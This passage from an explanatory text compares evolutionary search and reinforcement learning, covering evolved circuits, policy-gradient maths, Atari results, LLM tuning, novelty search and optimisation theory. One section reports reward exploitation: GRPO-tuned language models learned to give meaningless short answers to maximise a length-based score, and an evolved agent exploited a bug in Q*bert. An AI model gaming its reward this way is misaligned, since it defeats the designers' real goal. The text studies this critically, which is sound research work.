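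The output doesn't help much either. It looks clean and digital because the score rewarded that, and many different mechanisms could produce it. Thompson and Layzell had to probe inside the circuit, or run it under abnormal conditions, to learn anything about how it worked.

Even so, Thompson and Layzell could describe what the circuit's parts do. Part A oscillates, B and C read the oscillation, and the loop in C holds the answer. The only role they couldn't assign to anything in the diagram was storing the pulse length.

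An engineer could also restrict the search to conventional clocked circuits, which would make the search space smaller and the resulting circuits much easier to analyse. But the restriction may exclude the best solutions, and conventional designs may be hard to improve by small random changes. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1996), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, accept that removing the restriction has drawbacks, because simulations become unreliable and robustness to noise and faults becomes a separate problem. The tone circuit is remarkably small, which supports unconstrained search, but it stops working properly near a light bulb, which supports the restriction.

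### Other chips and other temperatures

As a remedy, Thompson planned to score each candidate on about ten chips at once, taken from different batches and run at different temperatures and supply voltages. A quirk of one chip would then be useless on the others. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. He hoped, but did not promise, that a general solution would be easier to find than a specialised one.

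Thompson and Layzell returned to the problem in 2000 with *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*. According to Silva and Floriano's *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, one of its aims was to tell the same two tones apart with a robust circuit.

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory instead tried evolving the circuit again whenever conditions changed. Tech Briefs describes a simulation in which they evolved an AND gate at 27°C. The gate got worse as the temperature rose to 180°C, but evolving it again at that temperature brought it close to correct behaviour. NASA's *Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers* proposes the same approach for spacecraft, with a processor that detects when a circuit is degrading and reconfigures it. The processor can only do this if it can measure the fault, so the spacecraft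 must also carry a way to test the circuit.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) explain in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* that work on evolving circuits directly on FPGAs nearly stopped because the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip and makers of later chips kept secret what the configuration bits meant. Evolving those bits directly became practical again after hobbyists and researchers worked out the format for a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

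Whitley and colleagues used this chip to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces pulses at a chosen rate. They scored each circuit by counting its pulses for one second. The best circuit met the target during the run, but its pulses came at irregular intervals, and later counts were off by as much as 100 per second. It produced no output on two other chips of the same model and ran at a completely different frequency on a third. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose sharply, and then the output stopped until the chip cooled.

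They also ran a simple hand-designed oscillator on four chips. Its frequency varied from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. So supposedly identical chips differ, but the oscillator worked on all four.

Researchers have since evolved tone discriminators on other hardware. *Evolution in Materio* describes a version that used the physics of a material instead of an FPGA, with tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. Its score was the percentage of samples on the correct side of a threshold, similar to the kind that had failed for Thompson. Only some attempts succeeded. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA (2022)* reports a replication of Thompson's experiment on the iCE40, with a setup that can load over 130 times as many circuits per second as earlier ones. At that speed, testing every candidate on many chips and at many temperatures would take much less time.

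## The same tasks given to evolution and to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is of little use for designing an antenna or a circuit, because neither one chooses actions. But evolution and reinforcement learning can both search for a policy, such as a neural network that plays a video game or answers questions. Since 2017 several groups have given both methods the same tasks, which makes it possible to see which results depend on the search method.

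### How reinforcement learning changes a policy

Michie improved his matchbox machine by adding and removing beads. A neural network has weights instead of beads, and the computer uses the policy gradient to work out whether to raise or lower each one.

Suppose the agent takes a single action a, with probability p(a), and receives the reward R(a). Its average reward J is the sum of p(a) × R(a) over all actions. The weights affect J only through the probabilities, so a small change in one weight changes J at the rate

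slope of J = sum of R(a) × slope of p(a)

To add this up directly, the computer would have to try every action. Instead, it multiplies and divides each term by p(a):

slope of J = sum of p(a) × R(a) × (slope of p(a) ÷ p(a))

This is an average over the actions the policy actually takes, so the computer can estimate it by letting the agent act. The fraction in brackets is the slope of the logarithm of p(a), which gives the usual form:

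policy gradient = average of R(a) × slope of log p(a)

The slope of log p(a) is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely, and the reward determines the size of that change. Dividing by p(a) corrects for the agent taking some actions more often than others, which would otherwise strengthen those actions just for being common.

In a longer episode, the algorithm adds together the slopes for all the actions. The environment's responses also affect how likely an episode is, but they drop out of the formula because the weights don't determine how the environment responds to an action. This allows model-free learning, in which the agent improves from its own experience without a model that predicts the results of its actions.

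### How an evolution strategy changes a policy

An evolution strategy ignores the individual actions. It adds random noise to the whole list of weights, θ, runs the resulting policy and records its score, F. The noise is σ × ε, where ε is a list of random numbers from a bell curve and σ sets their size. The estimate is

evolution-strategy gradient = average of F(θ + σε) × ε ÷ σ

Noise that led to a high score counts for more in this average, so the weights move towards it. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, derive this formula in the same way as the policy gradient, but with randomly chosen weights instead of randomly chosen actions. The formula gives the slope of a blurred score, in which the value at each point is the average of the scores around it.

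### One example with both

For example, a policy with a single weight θ might choose between two actions, A and B. It picks A with probability p = sigmoid(θ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−θ), and otherwise picks B. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the average reward equals p. The slope of the sigmoid is p × (1 − p). At θ = 0, p is 0.5, so the true gradient of the average reward is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The policy gradient uses the slope of the log-probability of the chosen action, which is 1 − p = 0.5 for A and −p = −0.5 for B. The evolution strategy perturbs θ by +1 and −1 and averages each perturbed policy's score over many plays.

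| Method | What it tries | Score | Multiplied by | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | action A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Policy gradient | action B | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Evolution strategy | θ = 1 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.731 |
| Evolution strategy | θ = −1 | 0.269 | −1 | −0.269 |

The policy picks A and B equally often, so the policy gradient averages 0.25, the exact value. The evolution strategy gives (0.731 − 0.269) ÷ 2, or about 0.23, which is a little low because the sigmoid flattens on both sides. Perturbing θ by only 0.1 gives 0.2498, but then the two scores differ by just 0.05, and it takes many more plays to tell that difference from luck.

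The policy gradient is right on average, but a single trial gives either 0.5 or 0. Most programs therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from the reward before multiplying. With a baseline of 0.5, action A gives 0.5 × 0.5 and action B gives −0.5 × −0.5, so every trial gives 0.25. In real problems, a good baseline reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it.

### Which action deserves the credit

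When an agent wins a game of a thousand moves, the basic policy gradient makes every move it played more likely, including the blunders. Working out which moves deserve the reward is called credit assignment. Over many games the undeserved credit averages out, but longer games add more noise. Salimans and colleagues show that when individual actions are only weakly correlated with the result, the variance of the policy gradient grows almost in proportion to the number of actions.

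Two common remedies are discounting and value functions. Discounting gives later rewards less weight, so each action gets credit mainly for what happens soon afterwards. A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward the agent can expect from a given situation, which makes it possible to tell whether an action made things better or worse than expected. Both can bias the gradient, and discounting does so when an action's benefits come only much later.

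An evolution strategy draws its noise once and keeps it for the whole episode, so taking more actions adds no noise of this kind. Salimans and colleagues tested this on the video game Pong by letting the agent choose a move on every frame, or on every second, third or fourth frame. The agent learned about equally fast in all four cases.

The disadvantage is that each episode yields only one number, and the computer has to adjust every weight using those numbers. In theory, the number of steps needed can grow in proportion to the number of weights. Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the size of the network. If you feed a network every input twice, it has twice as many input weights, but the problem is no harder.

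### Robots and video games

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks to control six simulated robots, using either an evolution strategy or TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The evolution strategy matched TRPO's final performance on all six tasks. It needed 0.3 times as many time steps as TRPO for a swimming robot and 7.9 times as many for a two-legged walker.

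"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" also compares networks trained with an evolution strategy on 51 Atari games with published results for A3C, a policy-gradient method with a value function. The evolution strategy did better on 23 games and worse on 28. It used a billion frames per game, about three times as many as A3C, but roughly the same amount of computation because it didn't have to calculate gradients through the network.

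Its main practical advantage was that it was easy to spread over many machines. Each processor can reproduce the others' noise from a known random seed, so they only need to exchange scores. Training a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440.

The method was unreliable at first. In some games, a network with random noise in its weights tended to choose the same action whatever was on the screen, so the search had few differences in behavior to compare. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the signals inside the network to make it more sensitive to small changes in the picture. As with the antenna, small changes in the representation had to produce useful variety.

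In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tried a simpler evolution strategy from the 1970s on eight of the games. In each round it made 798 noisy copies of a network with 1.7 million weights, kept the best 50 and took a weighted average of them. They also wrote their own version of OpenAI's method and ran both methods three times on each game.

The first two columns of scores in the table come from Salimans and colleagues and the last two from Chrabaszcz and colleagues, with one number for each run.

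| Game | A3C, 1 day | OpenAI's method, 1 hour | OpenAI's method again, 5 hours | 1970s method, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 13,236 | 744 | 4,617 / 1,306 / 714 | 1,591 / 965 / 704 |
| Breakout | 552 | 9.5 | 26 / 19 / 14 | 106 / 80 / 13 |
| Pong | 11.4 | 21 | 21 / 21 / 21 | 21 / 11 / −10 |
| Q*bert | 13,752 | 147.5 | 12,775 / 5,075 / 4,300 | 263,242 / 16,673 / 5,137 |
| Seaquest | 2,300 | 1,390 | 1,424 / 1,040 / 960 | 2,850 / 1,203 / 947 |
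| Space Invaders | 2,215 | 678.5 | 2,327 / 1,889 / 1,707 | 2,186 / 1,685 / 1,648 |

The huge score in Q*bert came from a bug in the game. Even without the bug, runs of the same algorithm on the same game could differ by a factor of six. A count of 23 games against 28, with one score per game, is therefore weak evidence about which method is better. Neither evolution strategy was clearly better than the other. The 1970s method was significantly better in nine of the 24 pairs of runs and significantly worse in seven. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw both get stuck in local optima for long periods.

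### Tuning a language model with 30 noisy copies

When reinforcement learning tunes a language model, the model is the policy, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and a complete answer is an episode. The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. PPO and GRPO are two common policy-gradient methods. PPO limits how much each update can change the probability of a token, and usually has a second network as a value function. GRPO drops the second network and compares each answer with other answers to the same question.

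Suppose GRPO draws eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong answer gets about −0.6. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO applies each answer's number to every token in that answer. GRPO therefore gives credit to the whole answer, much as an evolution strategy gives credit to the whole run, but it still adds noise one token at a time.

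*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that evolution strategies can handle models with billions of weights, which until recently most researchers had thought they could not. In each round, the computer makes 30 copies of the model, adds slightly different noise to all the weights of each copy, and scores its answers. It rescales the 30 scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies each copy's noise by its rescaled score to update the model. Each copy always chooses its most likely next token, so differences in score come only from the noise in the weights.

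A population of 30 is surprisingly small. Qiu and colleagues contrast it with the 10,000 or more used in earlier work on much smaller networks, although Chrabaszcz and colleagues had managed with 798. A small population may be enough because tuning a trained model is a much simpler problem than you would expect from its number of weights. Ba and colleagues found that larger models need fewer copies. With a model of half a billion weights, 16 copies did clearly worse than 64, but with 3 billion weights the difference almost disappeared.

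The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In the first version of the paper, evolution scored 60.5% with a Qwen model of 3 billion weights, against 32.5% for the best reinforcement-learning run. The latest version adds stronger reinforcement-learning programs, labelled "v" (the earlier ones are labelled "z"). The best of these scores 43.8%, which cuts evolution's lead from 28 points to about 17.

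| Model | Untuned | Best "z" run | Best "v" run | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy scores highest in every row. It used the same settings throughout, while the researchers tuned the settings for each reinforcement-learning run. But the choice of program matters about as much as the choice of method. On the smallest Qwen model, GRPO scored at most 0.5% in one program and 13.0% in another, while the evolution strategy beat the best reinforcement-learning run on that model by less than one percentage point.

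Abdi, Gupta and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) then got the opposite result in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They trained two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, using Qiu's program for the evolution strategy and a standard library for GRPO. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, but most of the differences were small. On Countdown with Qwen 1.5B, for example, GRPO scored 56.4% and the evolution strategy 53.0%.

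The exception was Llama 1B on Countdown, where GRPO scored 37.6% and the evolution strategy 15.2%. Qiu and colleagues had reported a similar 16.8% for the evolution strategy on this model, but only 14.9% for their best reinforcement-learning run. The two papers' results for this model therefore differ mainly in the reinforcement-learning score. Together, the papers show that an evolution strategy can compete with reinforcement learning on small models, but not that it is generally better.

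### Does evolution exploit the score less?

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward exploitation, or earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend. They tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to give shorter answers to questions. The score depended on length and did not directly reward correctness, so a model could score well with short, nonsensical answers.

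They also measured how far each tuned model had moved from the original, using the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. It is zero if the models behave identically. With GRPO, the researchers could subtract a penalty for this divergence from the reward. They ran each setting four times, for 1,000 rounds.

| Method | Weight of the penalty | Average reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
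|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | none |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | none |
| Evolution strategy, smaller noise | no penalty | 0.889 | 0.274 | none |
| Evolution strategy, larger noise | no penalty | 0.919 | 0.813 | none |

The averages leave out the runs that exploited the reward, so the results in the first two rows look better than they were. With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes learned to answer with a few meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy never did this, even though it was trained without a penalty. Its rewards also varied much less between runs.

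Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, GRPO samples random tokens at every position, so it has many chances to find one that earns a high reward, and it then makes that token more likely. Second, an evolution strategy optimises the average score of a neighbourhood of models. If a trick works only with very particular weights, most of the noisy copies nearby will fail at it, and the average will stay low.

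The second explanation is plausible for fragile tricks, but averaging over noisy copies does not rule out a trick that still works when the weights change a little. The evolution strategy that found the bug in Q*bert also averaged over noisy copies. The antenna engineers added noise while scoring too, which protected their designs against errors in bending the wire but would not have corrected a badly chosen score.

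The experiment is also small, covering one model, one task and one kind of exploitation, and the table includes only eight runs of the evolution strategy. Even if 30% of such runs exploited the reward, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in eight. The researchers report similar results with other settings. They also suggest that models tuned this way are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails, which this experiment did not test.

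### Forgetting

Abdi and colleagues found that evolution changes a model's weights far more than GRPO does, although the low KL divergence suggests a gentle change. After 500 rounds on Countdown, evolution had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95% of the weights practically unchanged, while the evolution strategy changed most of them.

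The evolved model also lost some of its existing ability to choose a sensible continuation for a text. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests this ability, fell by about 10% from its best value, while the GRPO model's accuracy stayed steady. Performance on Countdown had almost stopped improving after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling. Stopping earlier would have avoided some of that loss with little effect on Countdown performance.

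Abdi and colleagues blame the large changes in the weights. Ba and colleagues dispute this. In their experiments, evolution moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but the models mostly kept their other abilities. Most of the changes were tiny, and resetting many of them to zero had little effect on the trained task.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Ba et al., 2026) explains the long distance as a random walk. Many changes to a model's weights have almost no effect on its score, so nothing pulls the search back when noise pushes it in those directions, and the small steps add up over hundreds of rounds.

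Ba and colleagues suspect that Abdi's model had overfitted, becoming too specialised to its training set of only 200 problems. They may be right, but they tested other abilities and not HellaSwag, so they have not shown that overfitting was the cause. Both groups' results are consistent with forgetting that depends on the task, the amount of data and when training stops. Teams that tune a model this way should test the abilities they want to keep.

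### One good answer or many different ones

The two methods also differ in how varied the resulting model's answers are. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves the same 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the second model does better, at 60% to 50%. With ten attempts, the first solves 99.9% of the problems at least once, while the second stays at 60%. Researchers call the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts pass@k.

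Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely. A model produces common correct answers more often than rare ones, so the common ones are rewarded more often and the rare ones can disappear. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On school mathematics problems, the evolved models usually matched the models tuned with reinforcement learning when each had two attempts, and did better with more. With enough attempts, some untuned models also overtook the versions tuned with reinforcement learning, but they did not overtake the evolved ones.

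Several of these researchers also worked on Qiu's paper, so it matters that Ba and colleagues, a different group, found the same pattern. Their differences were small, however. With a 1.5-billion-weight model on four mathematics tests, the average results were:

| Method | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 47.7% | 77.4% |
| GRPO | 52.9% | 78.0% |
| Evolution strategy | 49.9% | 78.9% |

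Here GRPO is three points ahead with one attempt, and the evolution strategy is less than one point ahead with 32. Some of the larger gains are on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question. On such a test, 32 random guesses will almost certainly include the right option, so a gain there may only mean that the model gives more varied answers.

A user who needs one answer would therefore prefer GRPO here, while someone who can check answers automatically, for example by running a program, would benefit more from variety. Ba and colleagues also tried evolution followed by GRPO. On the same four tests, this combination reached 52.3% with one attempt, nearly as good as GRPO alone, and 79.2% with 32 attempts, better than either method alone.

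### What the choice of method leaves the same

The choice of method affects which good solution the search finds. On the simulated humanoid, some evolved policies walked sideways or backwards, which Salimans and colleagues never saw with TRPO. The score rewarded both these gaits and the ones TRPO found, so the difference came from the search method.

Neither method can check whether the score describes the right goal, and outperforming the other method doesn't show that a solution is optimal. In the tests by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, all three Pong players evolved with OpenAI's method scored 21 points in every game, the maximum possible. On Countdown, however, the best 3-billion-weight model still failed on about 40% of the puzzles. Its 17-point lead over reinforcement learning doesn't show how well a model of that size could do.

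Both methods also produce networks that are hard to interpret. Ba and colleagues found that the evolution strategy's largest changes were mostly in the parts of the network that rescale signals and pass information between tokens, while GRPO's were in the parts that read tokens in or choose the next one. This shows where each method changes the network, but not how the tuned model solves a puzzle. Even after the researchers discounted the smallest changes, as many as a hundred million changed weights could remain in a 1.5-billion-weight model, and nobody has explained what they do together.

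## A maze in which getting closer leads to a dead end

Evolution strategies and policy gradients both move towards whatever raises the score. This works only if scores improve along the way to the solution. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) studied a task where they do not, evolving simulated robots to find the exits of two mazes in which some dead ends come close to the exit. In the harder maze, selecting the robots that ended nearest to the exit almost never produced one that reached it, while selecting those that ended somewhere new almost always did.

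### Two scores for the same robots

Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that showed roughly where the exit was. A small neural network converted these readings into commands to turn and drive. After a fixed time, the program recorded where the robot ended up.

The evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, changes the wiring of a network as well as its weights. It starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections by mutation. Lehman and Stanley used a population of 250 and changed only the score between the two versions of the experiment.

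In the first version, the score was *b* − *d*, where *d* is the robot's final distance from the exit and *b* is a constant that keeps the score positive. In a maze without dead ends, this score would lead straight to the exit.

In the second version, the score was novelty. The program compared the robot's final position with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots that had been unusual in their time:

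novelty = average squared distance to the 15 nearest final positions

The program added a robot to the archive if the robot's novelty exceeded a threshold. It also checked whether each robot had reached the exit, but used the result only to end the search.

This made-up example uses the two nearest positions instead of 15. The start is at (0, 0) and the exit at (0, 10). Three earlier robots ended in a dead end at (−1, 7), (0, 7) and (1, 7), and a fourth never left the start.

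| New robot | Final position | Distance from exit | Squared distances to the two nearest | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, goes further into the dead end | (0, 8) | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| B, takes a side corridor | (6, 0) | 11.7 | 36 and 74 | 55 |

The distance score favours A, while novelty favours B, even though B ended further from the exit than it started. Once several robots have ended near (6, 0), another that ends there gets a low novelty score, so the search favours robots that go further down the corridor.

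### Runs solved

A robot solved the maze if it ended within five units of the exit. Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times on each maze and tested up to 250,000 robots per run. As a control, they ran the algorithm with random scores.

| Maze | Score | Runs solved, out of 40 | Average robots tested in solved runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | distance | 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | novelty | 40 | 18,274 |
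| Medium | random | 21 | not given |
| Hard | distance | 3 | not given |
| Hard | novelty | 39 | 35,109 |
| Hard | random | 4 | not given |

In the hard maze, the distance to the exit was no more useful as a score than random numbers. In one place, the paper gives four solved runs for the distance score instead of three, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

Selecting for novelty also worked better than selecting for distance when Lehman and Stanley evolved a two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, the robots selected for novelty walked 4.04 metres on average and those selected for distance walked 2.88. The best robot selected for novelty walked 13.7 metres, and the best selected for distance walked 6.8.

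The networks found by novelty search were also smaller. In the medium maze they had 25 connections on average, against 67 with the distance score. Part of this difference may come from the shorter runs, since NEAT keeps adding connections. The smaller networks should be easier to analyse, but the paper describes only the robots' routes, which were mostly direct, and not how the networks steered them.

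### Why a search stops short

The dead end near the exit is a local optimum, because a small change to the network leaves the robot where it is or takes it further away. In the medium maze, a robot needs to get only part of the way along the correct path to score better than the robots in the dead end. In the hard maze, it first has to pass through areas with much lower scores.

The more serious problem is that the score leads the search to the dead end. Researchers call such a score deceptive. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. This definition is loose because it depends on the algorithm and on how long people are willing to wait. The control runs give firmer evidence that the score is deceptive, since a score that guided the search toward the goal should have beaten random numbers.

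A search can also fail because it has too few trials. All 40 distance runs in the medium maze eventually succeeded, but many would probably have failed if they had been stopped after 20,000 robots. In the hard maze, more trials made little difference. Average progress had levelled off by 75,000 robots and stayed level up to 250,000.

Noisy scores are another cause, but the maze experiment does not test them. Suppose the current string in the count-the-ones problem has seven ones, a new string has six, and each reading is equally likely to be one too high or one too low. The program keeps the new string if its reading is at least as high as the current string's. This happens only when the six reads as seven and the seven reads as six, so the program accepts the worse string a quarter of the time. Measuring each string several times makes such mistakes less common but requires more computation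 for every trial.

*Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) proves that a simple evolutionary algorithm can solve some problems that have both noise and a gap in the scores. This guarantee is weak, because the proven upper bound on the running time grows exponentially with the length of the string.

### What a gap costs

For simple problems, theorists can calculate exactly how much a local optimum slows a search. They often study the one-parent algorithm, the version of the earlier eight-bit search that flips each of a string's *n* bits with probability 1/*n*.

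Take the count-the-ones problem first. If the string has *i* zeros, the algorithm can improve it by flipping one of them and leaving the other *n* − 1 bits alone. The chance of this is

*i* × (1/*n*) × (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹

The last factor is at least 1/e, where e is about 2.718, so the average wait is at most e*n*/*i* steps. Adding up the waits for every number of zeros gives

e*n* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

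which is about e*n* ln *n*. For *n* = 100, e*n* ln *n* is about 1,250 steps. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives a more exact formula, which comes to about 1,070. Either number is tiny compared with the 10³⁰ strings in the search space.

*Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) explains that the algorithm takes the same time on average whether the best string is all ones or any other hidden pattern, as long as the score counts the matching bits.

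Now put a gap in front of the best string. In a jump function with gap *k*, the score rises with the number of ones up to *n* − *k*, then falls, and is highest when all the bits are ones. With *n* = 100 and *k* = 3, the scores look like this:

| Number of ones | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 98 | 99 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 103 |

The search soon reaches 97 ones. After that it rejects any string with 98 or 99, so it has to flip the last three zeros in a single step and leave everything else alone. Doerr and Kötzing (2021), in *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy*, give the chance of this as

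(1/*n*)ᵏ × (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For *n* = 100 and *k* = 3, that chance is about one in 2.65 million, so the search takes about 2.65 million steps on average, roughly 2,000 times as many as it would without the gap. The average number of steps is on the order of *n*ᵏ, so a gap of four would take about 100 times as many steps as a gap of three.

Only 5,050 of the 10³⁰ strings have 98 or 99 ones, and all the other strings are ranked in the same order in both problems. A landscape can therefore look almost perfectly smooth and still be very hard to search if the few bad candidates lie just before the best one.

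*Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) notes that standard algorithms without recombination still need on the order of *n*ᵏ steps, however large their population. One classic algorithm that uses recombination needs at most on the order of *n*ᵏ⁻¹ steps.

### No free lunch

Novelty search beat the distance score in the mazes, but no method can beat the others on every problem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this in the 1990s and called it the no-free-lunch theorem. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives a precise version.

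If every function that assigns scores from a finite set to a finite set of candidates is equally likely, any two algorithms that never test the same candidate twice have the same average performance after *m* tests. This holds for any *m* and any measure of performance that depends only on the *m* scores found, because both algorithms reach each value of the measure on the same number of functions.

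For example, suppose the candidates are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each scores 0 or 1. Of the 16 possible scoring functions, four give exactly one candidate a 1. Whatever order an algorithm tests the candidates in, it finds the 1 on the first test for one of these four functions, on the second for another, and so on. Every algorithm therefore takes an average of 2.5 tests over the four functions.

In general, with *N* candidates of which *b* are best, finding a best one takes (*N* + 1)/(*b* + 1) tests on average. For strings of 100 bits with a single best one, that is about 6 × 10²⁹ tests. The one-parent algorithm solves the count-the-ones problem in about 1,250 steps because flipping one bit changes the score by exactly one, which means each score contains information about nearby strings. In a typical function, the scores of neighbouring strings are unrelated.

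A sharper version of the theorem shows that, when every problem in a set is equally likely, all algorithms perform equally on the set if and only if it is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives another problem in the set. A set of antenna problems would then have to include cases in which bending a wire very slightly changes the antenna's gain completely, and most of these are physically impossible. Igel and Toussaint show that a set fails the condition if the scores of neighbouring candidates must always differ by less than the full range of scores.

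This means that some algorithms can be better than others on real problems, but it does not show which ones. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that assuming some functions are more likely than others does not avoid the theorem, because it reappears if you average over all the ways of assigning those likelihoods. You need a reason to think that the algorithm suits the problems you have. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real learning problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the world that the theorem cannot settle. In the hard maze, scoring robots by their distance from the exit seemed sensible too, but it led them into a dead end.

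### Guarantees for small tables

Some reinforcement learning methods provably find the best policy if the problem is small enough. Q-learning keeps a table with one number, Q, for each action in each situation. Q estimates how much reward will follow, with later rewards discounted. After each action, the program updates the number:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × highest Q in the next situation − old Q)

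Here α is the step size and γ is the discount, a number below 1. The program uses one estimate to correct another, which researchers call bootstrapping.

The discount makes the errors shrink, even though the targets are computed from the table's own estimates. If γ is 0.9 and every number in the table is wrong by at most 10, the new targets are wrong by at most 9 on average, and the next ones by at most 8.1. After 44 full rounds of exact updates, the largest error is below 0.1.

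*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Q-learning with a table converges under classical assumptions, mainly that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and that the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The numbers in the table then approach their true values, and choosing the action with the highest number gives an optimal policy. But this guarantee only covers the long run, and it doesn't help with a game like backgammon, whose table would be far too large.

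### Why the guarantee fails for large networks

A neural network can replace the table, but each of its weights affects the estimates for many situations, so correcting one estimate changes others. The errors can then grow instead of shrinking.

A textbook example needs only one weight, *w*. The estimated value is *w* in situation 1 and 2*w* in situation 2. Situation 1 always leads to situation 2, the episode then ends, and there is never any reward, so the correct value of *w* is 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, an update in situation 1 changes *w* to

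*w* + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2*w* − *w*) = 1.08*w*

If the program updates only in situation 1, *w* grows by 8% each time and reaches 47 times its starting value after 50 updates. An update in situation 2 would multiply *w* by 0.6. An agent acting in this environment visits both situations equally often, so *w* shrinks to 0, as it should.

The failure requires three ingredients, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad: estimates that share weights, bootstrapping, and off-policy learning, which means learning from situations in different proportions from those the current policy would meet. Removing one ingredient can restore a guarantee of convergence. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a simple bootstrapping method converges when the estimates are weighted sums and the data come from the policy itself. This is not a complete remedy for neural networks, and *Learning to Play* cites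 a case in which training diverged even with such data.

In practice, programs that combine all three ingredients often work. The best-known are deep Q-networks, which learned to play Atari games. According to *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021), they calculate their targets with a separate copy of the network, called the target network, which changes more slowly and so makes training more stable. But good results on Atari games don't prove that training will converge elsewhere.

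### Exploration

Even an agent that stores its estimates in a table may keep collecting a small reward nearby and never discover a larger one further away if it always chooses the action with the highest estimate. To find the larger reward, it has to try other actions, which reinforcement learning researchers call exploration.

Agents commonly explore by choosing a random action some of the time, for example 10% of the time. Suppose there are four possible moves, and the agent must make three specific moves in a row that it currently rates as bad. Each has a chance of 0.1 × 1/4, or one in 40, so the chance of all three is one in 64,000. As with the jump function, each extra step multiplies the expected number of attempts, here by 40.

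Some reinforcement learning researchers therefore reward agents for curiosity, meaning for reaching situations they have not seen before. Lehman and Stanley describe novelty search as related to this work. Novelty search differs in that it compares whole robots over generations, while a curious agent explores during its own training.

### Getting lost in open spaces

The success of novelty search depended on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could wander into an endless empty area. Novelty search then solved the maze in only five of 100 runs and the distance score in two, which is not a significant difference. Ending at a slightly different place outside the maze always counted as new, so robots could earn novelty without learning to avoid walls.

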